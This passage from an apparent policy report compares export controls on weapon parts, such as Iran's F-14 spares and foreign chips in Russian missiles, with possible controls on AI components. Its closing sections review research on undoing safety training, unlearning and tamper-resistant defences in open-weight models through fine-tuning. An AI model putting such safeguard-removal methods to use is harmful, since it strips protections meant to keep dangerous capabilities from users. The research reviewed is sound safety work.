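| Has an official ruling already placed it under Commerce's rules? | No | No |
| Is it a fastener or similar small hardware? | Yes, so the test releases it | No |
| Does an unlisted product, already in production, use the same or an equivalent part? | No need to check | No |
| Did its developer expect both listed and unlisted products to use it? | No need to check | No |
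| Did its developer make it for general use, with no particular product in mind? | No need to check | No |
| Result | Not specially designed | Specially designed |

The fastener release covers screws, bolts, rivets, washers, springs, wire and solder "regardless of form or fit", so it includes even a bolt with a thread that no other aircraft uses. The release makes sense because bolts are cheap and easy to copy, and licensing them would overwhelm the licensing system with paperwork. It can't be based on how much the weapon needs the part, since an aircraft can't fly without bolts. A released bolt can go to most buyers without a licence, but it normally still falls under Commerce's general rules, including those on forbidden users and uses.

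An engine blade's tier depends on the engine it is made for. Category XIX of the Munitions List names certain military engines and controls parts specially designed for them, so the State Department controls a blade specially designed for one of those engines. If the engine falls under Commerce's entry 9A619, a very similar blade is a 600-series part. According to a Commerce rule on GovInfo, entry 9C619 also covers materials specially designed for engines and parts in either Category XIX or 9A619.

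The release for parts with a civilian counterpart can cover parts that are essential to a weapon. To qualify, a part must have the same function and performance as its civilian counterpart, and the same or equivalent form and fit. "Form" means shape and material, and "fit" means how a part connects to its surroundings. A changed form counts as equivalent if the maker changed it solely to make the part fit. If a company moves the mounting holes on an airliner's hydraulic pump so that it fits a fighter, the release still covers the pump, even if it is essential to the fighter. If the company also raises the pump's pressure, the release no longer applies. The reason for the release is that anyone can already buy the unmodified pump for an airliner. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted closed models no stronger than the best open model for the same reason.

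Two of the releases depend on what the developer knew at the time. A company can use them only if it can prove its case with documents from the period of development, such as design papers, marketing plans, patent applications or contracts. "Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness if someone deliberately avoided the facts. A developer therefore gains nothing by not asking who the customers will be. Commerce has another release for parts that the developer intended only for uncontrolled or very lightly controlled products.

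This is a fairly strict standard of proof, but it concerns only the part's original development. A part that a company developed in good faith for both civilian and military customers remains exempt if the civilian market later disappears. The wording does not require anyone to reassess an old part when engineers discover a new military use for it.

### Replacement parts

The US Commerce Department lets companies ship some replacement parts without applying for a licence, under conditions in the eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*. The original product must have reached its owner lawfully, and the owner must not have violated the terms of the original permission. The exporter may send parts only as one-for-one replacements for immediate repair. The old parts must then be destroyed abroad or returned to the supplier.

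The exception doesn't let an owner stockpile spares. If the original licence allowed some spares to accompany the product, the exporter can replace them as the owner uses them, but can't add to the stock. This limits how long a customer could keep a product running if the United States later stopped supplying spares.

The regulation also distinguishes repairing a product from extending what it can do. A part that improves the product's basic design characteristics, such as its accuracy, capability, performance or productivity, does not count as a replacement part. The paragraphs on servicing apply the same limit to software and to equipment sent away for overhaul. A company that returns a repaired radar with a longer range than the original licence allowed has gone beyond servicing.

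The line is less clear for reliability. In the "specially designed" test, Commerce treats a product as unchanged if its maker only improves its reliability or maintainability, for example by increasing the average time between failures. A new version that changes the product's basic performance counts as a new development. This rule is reasonable for ordinary product maintenance, but it understates the military value of reliability. An air force whose aircraft spend half as many days waiting for repairs can fly more missions with the same fleet, even though no single aircraft is faster or more accurate.

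The exception excludes the State Department's defense articles, and it bars 600-series parts from going to arms-embargoed countries. Exporters who use it for 600-series repairs elsewhere must record what they replaced, where the repaired item is, who received the part, and whether the old part was destroyed or returned. They must rely on the customer for much of this information, which is the exception's main weakness. Its main strength is that returning the worn part stops the customer from accumulating two, since a physical part can only be in one place.

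### Technical help, unfinished parts and parts inside other products

The State Department controls assistance as well as goods, because an embargoed air force may already have the parts it needs and lack only someone who knows how to install them. Under the eCFR's *Defense service*, helping a foreign person with the design, assembly, testing, repair, maintenance, modification or operation of a defense article is a "defense service", whether the help takes place in the United States or abroad. An American engineer who travels abroad to repair that air force's fighter with locally made parts would need permission.

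A related provision, 22 CFR 124.1, has long applied this requirement even when the engineer uses only public-domain information. For example, it can cover an engineer who uses a manual from a public library to repair a foreign government's engine. The rule can therefore reach someone who combines freely available pieces of information into a working repair, which a control on the individual pieces would miss.

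The definition's breadth is also its main problem, because it doesn't distinguish between replacing a gasket and redesigning a guidance system. One exemption, which CustomsMobile reproduces, reduces the burden for equipment in the inventories of NATO, its member governments, Australia, Japan or Sweden. It permits inspection, testing, calibration, repair and one-to-one replacement, but not modification. The State Department began revising the definition in *Revisions to Definition and Controls Related to Defense Services* (2024), but the text in force in June 2026 still had the old wording.

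Another provision stops exporters from avoiding control by shipping unfinished parts. The definition of a defense article includes forgings, castings, extrusions and machined bodies once they are "clearly identifiable" as defense articles by their mechanical properties, material, geometry or function. A plain bar of metal doesn't meet this standard, but a rough casting in the shape of the fighter's turbine blade probably does, even if it still needs drilling and coating. The threshold depends on how much of the finished part an expert can recognise, regardless of how much work remains.

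Under what practitioners call the see-through rule, a defense article also remains under State's control after someone builds it into a product that isn't on the Munitions List. Exporting a civilian survey aircraft with one listed military sensor would require State's permission because of the sensor. The regulations make specific exceptions, in which an integrated part moves to Commerce's jurisdiction along with the larger product.

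Commerce mostly uses percentages for foreign products with American contents. BIS gives the calculation:

US-origin controlled content (%) = value of controlled content ÷ value of the foreign-made item × 100

If the result is no higher than the *de minimis* level, the foreign product falls outside the American regulations. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* gives the current levels, and its older *De minimis Rules Guidelines* explains how they apply to the 600 series.

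| US-origin content | Destination of the foreign-made product | Highest share that escapes US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Most controlled items | Countries under the strictest controls, such as Iran and North Korea | 10% |
| Most controlled items | Anywhere else | 25% |
| 600 series, paragraphs .a to .x | Arms-embargoed countries, including China | None |
| 600 series, paragraphs .a to .x | Anywhere else | 25% |
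| 600 series, paragraph .y | Countries under the strictest controls, Belarus, China and Russia | None |
| 600 series, paragraph .y | Anywhere else | No limit |

Suppose a foreign company builds a $2 million drone with $300,000 worth of ordinary controlled American electronics. The electronics make up 15% of the drone's value, so American rules apply to a sale to Iran but not to Brazil. If the drone instead contains one $500 part from paragraph .x of a 600-series entry, American rules still apply to a sale to China, even though the part is only 0.025% of the drone's value.

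A percentage of value is easy to calculate and gives companies a clear answer, but it is a poor measure of what a part contributes. A guidance system may not work without one cheap chip, and raising the price of the finished product lowers the part's share even if nothing else changes. Commerce has set the level at zero for the cases where this worries it most. These include certain chip-making machines bound for Macau or an arms-embargoed country, if they contain even one American integrated circuit of a specified kind.

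### Missiles: range, payload and "capable of"

The Missile Technology Control Regime limits exports according to what a complete system could do. The United States, Britain, West Germany, France, Italy, Canada and Japan announced it in April 1987 as a shared policy that each government carries out through its own laws.

Category I covers rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, at least 300 kilometres. It also covers their most important subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets. Members apply a strong presumption against exporting any of these, and they have agreed not to transfer the factories that make them. Category II covers less sensitive items, including many propellants, materials, electronics and test equipment, along with some smaller missiles. Governments decide on these exports case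 by case.

A seller could try to stay out of Category I by advertising a rocket with a heavy payload and a range just under 300 kilometres. The regime therefore directs governments to consider whether the user could trade payload for range. The basic physics shows why. Leaving aside air resistance and the pull of gravity during the burn, a rocket's final speed and its greatest range over flat ground are:

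speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass after the fuel is gone)

range = speed² ÷ 9.81

An imaginary rocket has 1,500 kilograms of structure, 2,800 kilograms of propellant and an exhaust speed of 2,200 metres a second. With a payload of 1,000 kilograms, its mass is 5,300 kilograms at launch and 2,500 once the propellant is burned, which gives it a speed of about 1,650 metres a second and a range of about 280 kilometres. With a payload of 500 kilograms, the masses fall to 4,800 and 2,000 kilograms, the speed rises to about 1,930 metres a second and the range rises to about 380 kilometres. The owner gets the extra range by reducing the payload, without adding or repairing any part. The rocket is in Category I whichever payload it carries, although classifying it only by its range with the heavier payload would put it just outside.

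The regime is also stricter than the "specially designed" test for some parts. Where an entry uses the phrase "capable of" or "usable in", the part only has to be suitable for the purpose, according to BIS, even if nobody designed, configured or modified it for a missile. BIS notes that any memory circuit built to military specifications would be "capable of" operation in a guidance system. This wording covers parts made for other uses, which the "specially designed" test can miss. But it would cover an enormous number of ordinary goods if every entry used it, so it works best alongside a narrow technical description.

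A larger system that contains a Category I item also counts as Category I, unless the item cannot be separated, removed or copied. This is a more selective version of the see-through rule because it depends on whether the buyer could recover the sensitive part.

Fixed thresholds can become outdated. The regime's founders set the range and payload thresholds for Category I with missiles in mind, but by 2020 large surveillance drones also met them. That year the United States decided to treat unmanned aircraft with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, even when their range and payload put them in Category I.

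### Tools for "intrusion software"

Through the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013, its members tried a part-by-part approach to hacking software. Companies had been selling surveillance systems to governments that used them against journalists and dissidents. The members defined "intrusion software" as software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a device's protections, and then to extract data, alter data, or make a program run instructions from outside.

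They controlled the systems and software that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but left intrusion software itself off the list. The controls therefore covered a company exporting the system used to control an infected phone, but not a traveller carrying that phone across a border. In the terms used for AI parts, they restricted the enabling tools.

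Security researchers objected that their work needs many of the same things. Someone who finds a flaw in a foreign company's program often has to send working attack code to prove the flaw exists, and the explanation of that code could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Companies that test their clients' defences also use tools that generate and deliver attacks. Requiring a licence for each exchange would leave users exposed while officials processed the application. When Commerce proposed its version of the control in May 2015, it received more than 200 comments, most of them critical, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate.

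The 2017 amendment narrowed the control on tools by replacing "operation" of, and "communication with", intrusion software with "command and control". It also exempted cyber incident response and vulnerability disclosure from the technology control. BIS now defines vulnerability disclosure as reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. This meets the researchers' main objection, but it makes classification depend partly on the recipient and the purpose. The same explanation of a flaw can be exempt when a researcher sends it to the software's maker and controlled when she sells it to a surveillance company.

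Software updates needed separate treatment because a program that installs new code on other people's machines can resemble a tool for delivering an attack. The amendment exempts update software if it operates only with the permission of the system's owner or administrator, and if the updated program is neither intrusion software nor a controlled tool for it. An update that turns a harmless program into an attack tool therefore doesn't qualify, even if the update file looks harmless on its own.

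## Have uncontrolled parts kept restricted weapons working?

In several well-documented cases, countries have repaired, extended or built restricted weapons using parts that exporters controlled loosely or not at all. Showing that the parts arrived is usually easier than showing how much difference they made.

### Spares for Iran's F-14s

Iran bought 79 American F-14 fighters in the 1970s, when the two countries were allies. After the 1979 revolution, the United States cut off spare parts. By 2007 the jets were "largely grounded due to lack of parts", according to Senator Ron Wyden's office in *Wyden Provision Blocking Sale of F-14 Parts to Iran Passes Senate* (2007). Wyden was campaigning for a ban on sales, so his office had reason to stress how much Iran needed the parts.

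The United States retired its own F-14s in 2006, which left the Pentagon with about 76,000 parts to dispose of. According to AviationPros' *Pentagon Suspends Sale of F-14 Parts* (2007), the Pentagon decided to destroy at least 10,000 parts that it considered unique to the F-14 and planned to sell about 60% of the total, or roughly 46,000, without restrictions as general aircraft hardware.

The Pentagon's surplus sales were already letting restricted parts through. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, bought surplus equipment under a false identity. GAO's *DOD Excess Property* (2006) records that one of them paid about $58 for a mixed lot of 591 items that had originally cost $112,700. The lot included 82 microcircuits that the Pentagon's rules required it to destroy, 12 of them for the F-14. The investigator passed the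 buyer check with invented details and a fake utility bill. GAO also identified at least 79 buyers of 2,669 sensitive items in the eight months to June 2006. The Pentagon had put these parts in the right tier but sold them in boxes of unrestricted goods.

GAO's follow-up, *Sales of Sensitive Military Property to the Public* (2007), found a different failure. GAO compared the stock numbers of about 10 million surplus items with the Pentagon's control lists over seven months. The Pentagon sold 295 items in September 2006 that it should have destroyed or disabled, and none in the next six months except for about 1,400 in February 2007. It had only just classified those as sensitive, because they could be used on the F-14, and nobody had updated the screening software. The Pentagon tried to get the items back, but some customers denied ever receiving them.

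By then the Pentagon had suspended sales of F-14 parts. In April 2007, the Lawrence Journal-World's *Military limits inventory for surplus auctions* reported that the freeze covered 163,000 types of components, including parts from other aircraft and support equipment. A spokeswoman told Fox News that the aim was to "hold onto everything that could be used on the F-14" (*Pentagon Expands Ban On Surplus F-14 Part Sales*).

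The permanent ban became law that January in the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2008* (2008). It bars the Pentagon from selling F-14s, parts "unique to" them, and the tooling used to make either, except to American museums. It also prohibits export licences for the same items. The ban therefore left out the shared parts that the freeze had covered. Iran could look for shared parts wherever anyone maintained other aircraft that used them, while the retired American fleet was the obvious source of unique parts. That is a case for the narrower ban, although a missing shared part can also ground an aircraft.

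There is good evidence that surplus American parts reached Iran. Law enforcement officials described at least one case to the Associated Press, and Wyden's office said customs agents had found others. The evidence that these parts kept Iran's F-14s flying is much weaker. Iran kept some of the jets in service for decades, but it also stripped grounded aircraft for parts and learned to make some parts itself. No public count shows how many jets would have been grounded without the American surplus.

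### Iraq's longer-range Scuds

Iraq extended the range of Scud-B missiles that it had bought from the Soviet Union. The Scud-B carried a warhead of nearly a tonne about 300 kilometres, which was not far enough to reach Tehran from Iraq during the war of 1980–88. Iraqi engineers roughly halved the warhead's weight and made room for more propellant, which increased the range to about 600 to 650 kilometres. At first they built the new missile, the Al-Hussein, by cutting up other Scuds, using about three of the originals to make two.

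The lighter warhead alone would increase the range by a little under 40%, according to the simple rocket formula used for the missile regime and approximate masses for the Scud. The extra propellant accounts for most of the rest of the increase. The seller had limited Iraq's range by choosing which missile to supply, but this limit failed once Iraq had several hundred missiles and a workshop. The most important parts had no separate tier because they arrived inside complete missiles. Iraq later bought machinery and components from European companies to make more of the missile domestically.

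Iraq fired nearly 190 Al-Husseins at Iranian cities in early 1988, and dozens more at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991. The longer range made the missile less accurate than the Scud, and many broke up as they re-entered the atmosphere faster than their designers had planned. This is the best-documented of the older cases, because UN inspectors examined the factories, records and remaining missiles after the 1991 war. They accounted for all but two of the 819 Scuds Iraq had imported.

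### Pakistan's inverters

Pakistan's uranium programme lacked inverters for its gas centrifuges. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning at very high speed, and an inverter supplies its motor with alternating current at a much higher frequency than the mains. In the late 1970s Pakistan's buyers ordered about 30 inverters from the British branch of Emerson Electric, an American company. They used intermediaries and reportedly said that the inverters were for a textile mill. Inverters have ordinary industrial uses, and Britain did not restrict these at the time.

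In 1978 a member of Parliament, Frank Allaun, asked the government about the sale. Britain then tightened its controls and blocked a larger follow-up order. Pakistan's buyers responded by looking for inverter components, which were even more ordinary than the inverters. In 1980 Canadian police arrested three men in Montreal who had been buying such components, many from American manufacturers, and had already shipped some to Pakistan.

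The British control meant that Pakistan had to assemble the equipment from parts instead of buying it complete, which took time and skilled engineers but no new invention. Parliamentary records and the Canadian prosecution provide solid evidence of the purchases. Their contribution to the nuclear weapons that Pakistan tested in 1998 is harder to determine, because the programme also relied on centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands and on many other foreign parts.

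### Western electronics in Russian weapons

Russia's war against Ukraine has produced by far the largest body of evidence, because Ukrainians can take apart the Russian weapons they recover. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the first detailed study, *Silicon Lifeline* by Byrne, Somerville and colleagues, in 2022. It examined 27 modern Russian systems, including cruise missiles, communications systems and electronic warfare equipment, and found at least 450 different foreign-made components. Of these, 317 appeared to come from American companies, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022).

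Most of these parts belonged to a low tier or to none. MacAskill (2022), in *Exclusive-Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts*, reported that just over 80 of the microchips, about 18% of the total, had been subject to American export controls since at least 2014. Many of the others cost a few dollars and were of kinds also used in household goods such as microwaves. A 9M727 cruise missile contained 31 foreign components.

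The researchers compared the parts with manufacturers' product descriptions and serial numbers. Even so, RUSI's *矽生命線* (2022), the Chinese edition of the study, warns that counterfeits are common on the grey market, though it assumes that most of the parts were genuine. A counterfeit chip with an American label would still show that the missile needed such a chip, but not that an American control had failed.

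The parts mattered more for the missiles' accuracy than for their ability to fly. Jack Watling, one of the researchers, told the BBC that Russia's long-range missiles need Western microchips to be accurate. The BBC's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort* also reported the study's main prediction, that closing the loopholes might permanently degrade Russia's military.

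The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan tried to close them, in part through the Common High Priority List, which ranks the goods Russia most needs for its weapons. By 2024 the list contained 50 customs codes in four tiers.

| Tier | Goods | Reason for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits | Russia's precision weapons depend on them, Russia makes few of its own, and few companies elsewhere make them |
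| 2 | Other electronics, such as radio-navigation equipment and some capacitors | Russia can make some of these but prefers imports |
| 3 | More electronic parts, and mechanical and optical parts such as bearings | Russian weapons use them, but there are more suppliers |
| 4 | Equipment for making and testing electronics, and computer-controlled machine tools | They help Russia make parts itself |

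These tiers are based on whether Russian weapons use a part and how easily Russia could replace it, whereas the "specially designed" test is based on what the part's developer intended. A chip for washing machines can therefore be in the top tier. The weakness of this approach is that a single customs code covers an enormous number of harmless sales, and exporters must work out which buyers in third countries plan to resell to Russia.

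Foreign parts were still reaching Russian weapons four years after RUSI's prediction. Ukraine's military intelligence service lists the parts it finds on a public website. The list had 5,534 components from 190 weapons on 2 March 2026, according to DroneXL (2026). By August it had 5,816 from 202 weapons, according to LB.ua's *DIU identifies more than 5,800 foreign components in Russian weapons* (2026). Both counts come to about 29 components per weapon, so the total rose mainly because the service examined more weapons. Ukraine's prosecutors have since given a figure of more than 16,000, according to The Insider's *В российских беспилотниках и ракетах, атакующих Украину, нашли новые европейские комплектующие*. The two offices may well count differently, so the larger figure doesn't establish a trend.

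Manufacturing dates are more informative than totals because they distinguish new supplies from old stock. Ukraine shot down a Geran-4, a jet-powered attack drone, near Kyiv in August 2026. It contained nearly 100 foreign components, 12 of which had readable dates. Antena 3's *Componente europene și americane fabricate în 2026, descoperite în dronele rusești* reports that seven dated from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. At least some parts therefore went from factory to battlefield within months, despite the 2022 bans.

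Some manufacturers' replies to journalists show why this is difficult to stop. Infineon, a German chipmaker, said the part bearing its name was probably counterfeit. Harting, which makes connectors, said someone could take its products out of civilian equipment such as computers and reuse them in weapons. Investigators also found eight SIM cards from a Lithuanian mobile operator in Russian drones. SIM cards help drones navigate, but no export regime could reasonably treat them as weapon parts.

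### Machines for making chips

Chipmaking equipment raises the same problem one stage earlier in production. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking tools to China, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, have never gone to China. But the controls applied mainly to whole machines. Each machine contains thousands of parts, such as pumps, valves, lasers and power supplies, and companies could still sell many of those parts to Chinese buyers.

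Chinese factories used the spare parts and maintenance that remained available to repair machines they had bought before the controls. Upgrades that remained available could extend what those machines did, and subsystems could enable Chinese companies to build competing tools. American rules barred American staff from supporting the most advanced Chinese factories, but Dutch and Japanese suppliers could continue much of their servicing.

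In 2023 Huawei released a phone whose main chip came from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Outside analysts who took the phone apart concluded that SMIC had made the chip with a more advanced process than the controls were meant to allow, using an older generation of lithography machines. They thought this was slower and more wasteful than using the newest machines. The chip is strong evidence of what SMIC could make, but it doesn't show how much SMIC depended on continued servicing, since Chinese companies had also stockpiled tools and spares.

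In October 2025, a US House committee recommended that the government also restrict components that Chinese companies could use to build their own tools. In 2026, members of Congress proposed the MATCH Act, which would press allied governments to adopt American limits on tools and servicing. Toolmakers object that they would lose a large market and that Chinese customers would have more reason to support domestic suppliers. This objection is stronger for a common pump than for a lens that only one company can make.

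### What the controls achieved

A part that gets through may still arrive late, cost more or work badly. The Bank of Finland's Institute for Emerging Economies estimated that Chinese exporters' prices for restricted goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers and 9% for other buyers between 2021 and 2024. An 87% increase matters a great deal for a machine tool, but hardly at all for a $3 chip in a missile that costs over a million dollars.

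Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, found that the controls had some effect on trade, but Russia could still import large amounts of what its arms industry needed, mostly through intermediaries. TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month* cites an investigation that counted nearly 800,000 shipments of restricted goods to Russia between 2022 and 2024, worth close to $4 billion. The average shipment was worth about $5,000, small enough to be hard to spot among ordinary parcels.

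Substitution has sometimes failed. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian president's commissioner for sanctions, said that in 2023 Russia replaced the American processors in its Kinzhal missile with Russian ones. A missile that Ukraine shot down in May 2026 had American processors again. He concluded that the Russian versions had not worked well enough (Interfax-Ukraine, *Presidential commissioner*). If he is right, a complete cut-off, which Russia never faced, would have hurt it.

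Other denials may have succeeded. A group of Shahed attack drones that Ukraine examined in spring 2026 had no Dutch components, and Militarnyi's *Russia Replaces Dutch Components in Shaheds with Chinese and Taiwanese Ones* describes the replacements. According to Telegraf's *Зникли деталі з Нідерландів, але з'явилося дещо нове*, Vlasiuk told reporters that not every Shahed necessarily contains Dutch parts and called his optimism restrained. Even if Russia did lose its Dutch supplier, the drones still flew with the replacement parts.

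Vlasiuk's job is to argue for sanctions, and most of the recent evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have reason to stress both that sanctions work and that companies must do more. The physical parts are stronger evidence than the officials' conclusions, because manufacturers and foreign governments can check the markings.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because investigators find the parts that got through, in weapons that someone managed to build. If an embargo stops a missile from being finished, there is no wreckage to examine. Undetected smuggling is missing from the sample too, but that doesn't cancel out the missing cases where embargoes worked. So these cases show that uncontrolled parts can defeat a restriction, but not how often they do. GAO's second investigation was unusual because it checked a whole stream of sales, and it found that better screening stopped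 nearly all the leaks it could detect.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, doubt that governments can usefully restrict AI by component. They argue that AI systems contain no distinct hardware or software that a government could restrict without also impeding ordinary computing. The underlying neural networks date from work done between the 1960s and 1980s, and existing controls already cover many of the other parts. Compared with the F-14 case, nearly everything in an AI system would be like general aircraft hardware. They say each system is distinguished by the data it learned from.

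This argument is persuasive for architectures, code and harnesses, and partly for chips, which are also used for science and graphics. It is less persuasive for weights. A file of trained weights has no use except to run or build on that model, so restricting it does not affect ordinary software. Khlaaf and colleagues reply that outsiders can extract training data and parameters through a public interface, or replicate a model through distillation. That would weaken a control on weights, but how much depends on how much of a large model these methods can recover. They propose controlling sensitive data instead, especially personal data that could help a military find and track people. They acknowledge that this is very hard to apply to commercial models, which have often already been trained on such data.

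Some AI parts resemble unique spares. An adapter fits one base model, much as a fin panel fits one aircraft, so an official can at least ask which restricted model it belongs to. A harness or a general dataset works with many models, so it is more like the bolt. As in the Pakistani case, a rule against a finished adapter would leave its maker free to share the data and code that anyone could use to train another.

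The largest difference between aircraft and model weights is that aircraft wear out. The embargo on Iran worked slowly because aircraft use up tyres, seals and engine parts, so each year without supplies left fewer jets able to fly. Someone who holds a working copy of a model's weights can use it indefinitely without spares, even if parts are later banned. The copy may fall behind newer models, but it keeps the abilities it had.

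Copying removes the other advantages of physical control. When the Pentagon sold a microcircuit to one buyer, no other buyer could have it, and the department could at least try to buy it back. Iraq had to use up three Scuds to make two longer-range missiles. Someone who modifies a model keeps the original, can make any number of copies, and can discard hundreds of failed attempts with little loss, which Iraq could not do with its missiles.

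Physical parts are also easier to trace than model files. Ukraine has given partner governments hundreds of serial numbers from recovered components (President of Ukraine, *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers*, 2026), and a manufacturer may be able to match a number to a sale. A model file can have a digital fingerprint, but an ordinary fingerprint changes if even one weight is changed. An investigator who finds a modified model on a seized computer may not be able to tell who supplied the adapter, especially if the user has merged it into the weights.

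The comparison works best for computing power. Advanced chips are scarce and only a few companies make them, so controlling them can limit how many people a model serves, or how fast it runs, even after its weights have spread. But rented computing power and smaller models weaken these controls. The parts Ukraine showed diplomats in August 2026 included an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer for running AI in robots and cameras. According to TechRadar, it came from the wreckage of a new Russian cruise missile.

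## Can further training put back a capability that was removed?

Further training can often restore a capability that a developer removed from an open-weight model. Where researchers have done this and published enough to compare the computing used, it took less than 1% of what was used to train the model originally. The amount depends on whether the developer hid the capability, suppressed it or kept the model from learning it, and on whether the data needed to teach it is public.

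### Hidden, suppressed and never learned

Refusal training hides a capability by teaching a model that can explain a dangerous procedure to decline when asked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports the view that this training forms a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. An outsider who wants the explanation back only has to train the model to stop declining, which takes very little data.

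Unlearning suppresses a capability by training the finished model so that it can no longer use what it learned about a topic. A common method, RMU, pushes the internal activity that dangerous text produces towards a random pattern, while keeping the activity for ordinary text as it was. The model then does badly on questions about the topic, but much of the knowledge may survive in the weights. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) contains good evidence of this. When models that had unlearned both hazardous biology and hacking were fine-tuned on biology, they also regained knowledge of hacking. Biology texts don't teach hacking, so the weights must still have contained that knowledge.

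If the developer filters the relevant material out of the training data, the model learns the capability poorly or not at all. To restore it, an outsider has to train the model on data that contains the missing facts. Restoring a capability is therefore generally easiest after refusal training, harder after unlearning, and hardest after filtering.

How much training it takes to restore a filtered capability depends on the filter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights ignorant of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They then fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model did. At the largest size, a model trained with individual medical words and phrases removed needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as a model that had unlearned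 medicine. A model trained without whole medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many. One likely reason is that a document filter leaves in the medical sentences found in documents about other subjects.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Researchers have also tried to make the finished weights hard to retrain. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) aimed to make harmful adaptation cost at least as much as the original training, so that an adversary would rather start from scratch. Their method simulates an adversary's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attempt fails. It largely prevented a small language model from learning to identify people's gender, while the model could still classify their professions. This showed that the idea could work on one narrow task, but such a small model has far less knowledge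 to protect than a modern chatbot.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied a related method, TAR, to large language models. They reported that adversaries could not remove its safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps (updates of the weights). In outside tests, however, TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and its performance on unrelated tasks.

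The same thing has happened to other defences. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often claim their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while independent testers find that the best ones last several hundred. Developers usually test a defence against the attacks they had in mind, and outsiders can keep trying others.

Hossain and colleagues applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of a Llama model with added defences such as TAR. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised the score above 0.74 while reducing general ability by no more than 10%. The limit on lost ability matters because a damaged model may comply with every request without giving useful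 answers. The researchers tested whether refusals survive tampering, so their results don't show how well filtering the training data would have worked.

Unlearning has had similar results. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested further training on 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had undergone different unlearning treatments. On a test of hazardous biology and hacking knowledge, the training reversed 27 and 30 percentage points of the effect of two treatments, RMU and a variant of it. Some other versions recovered little, but only because unlearning had already ruined the model's general behaviour. Ranking safeguards only by their resistance to further training could therefore lead someone to choose a broken model.

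Newer methods resist further training somewhat better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares versions that had forgotten equally well and finds that adding its technique to an existing method consistently reduces how much further training recovers. But fine-tuning is only one way to reach knowledge that is still in the weights. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) warns that safeguards of this kind remain vulnerable to simpler methods that involve no training.

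Fine-tuning data doesn't always have to concern the forbidden topic to restore a capability. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can bring back unlearned content, and attributes this to syntax, but in *Beyond Forgetting* irrelevant data restored nothing. The results are compatible if harmless data works only when it resembles the missing material in some way. If so, an official could check a dataset for dangerous facts, find none, and approve it even though training on it would restore the capability.

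### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran the best-known test of filtering a language model's training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they removed documents related to biological threats from the data. The strong version of the filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. A weaker version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and put back those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

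The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They discarded many of the questions because a model could score 46% on the full set by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and had no apparent loss of general ability.

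The team then trained the filtered models on biothreat-related scientific text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times what safeguards added after training achieved. As a share of the original training, the whole attempt came to:

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.055%

By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues say that several hundred training steps or fewer consistently undo earlier safeguards. At the same number of tokens per step, 300 steps would be about 9 million tokens, or less than 0.002% of the original training.

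The comparison included circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It does this with low-rank adapters, the same kind of small correction that an outsider can train to undo it. Circuit breaking quickly became ineffective even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same articles did not give them any knowledge of biological threats.

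It is less clear how much protection 10,000 steps provide. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same result as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs about $50 in rented chips. O'Brien and colleagues describe it as resistance, but agree that the amount of training is small in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more, and a few thousand extra steps cost very little.

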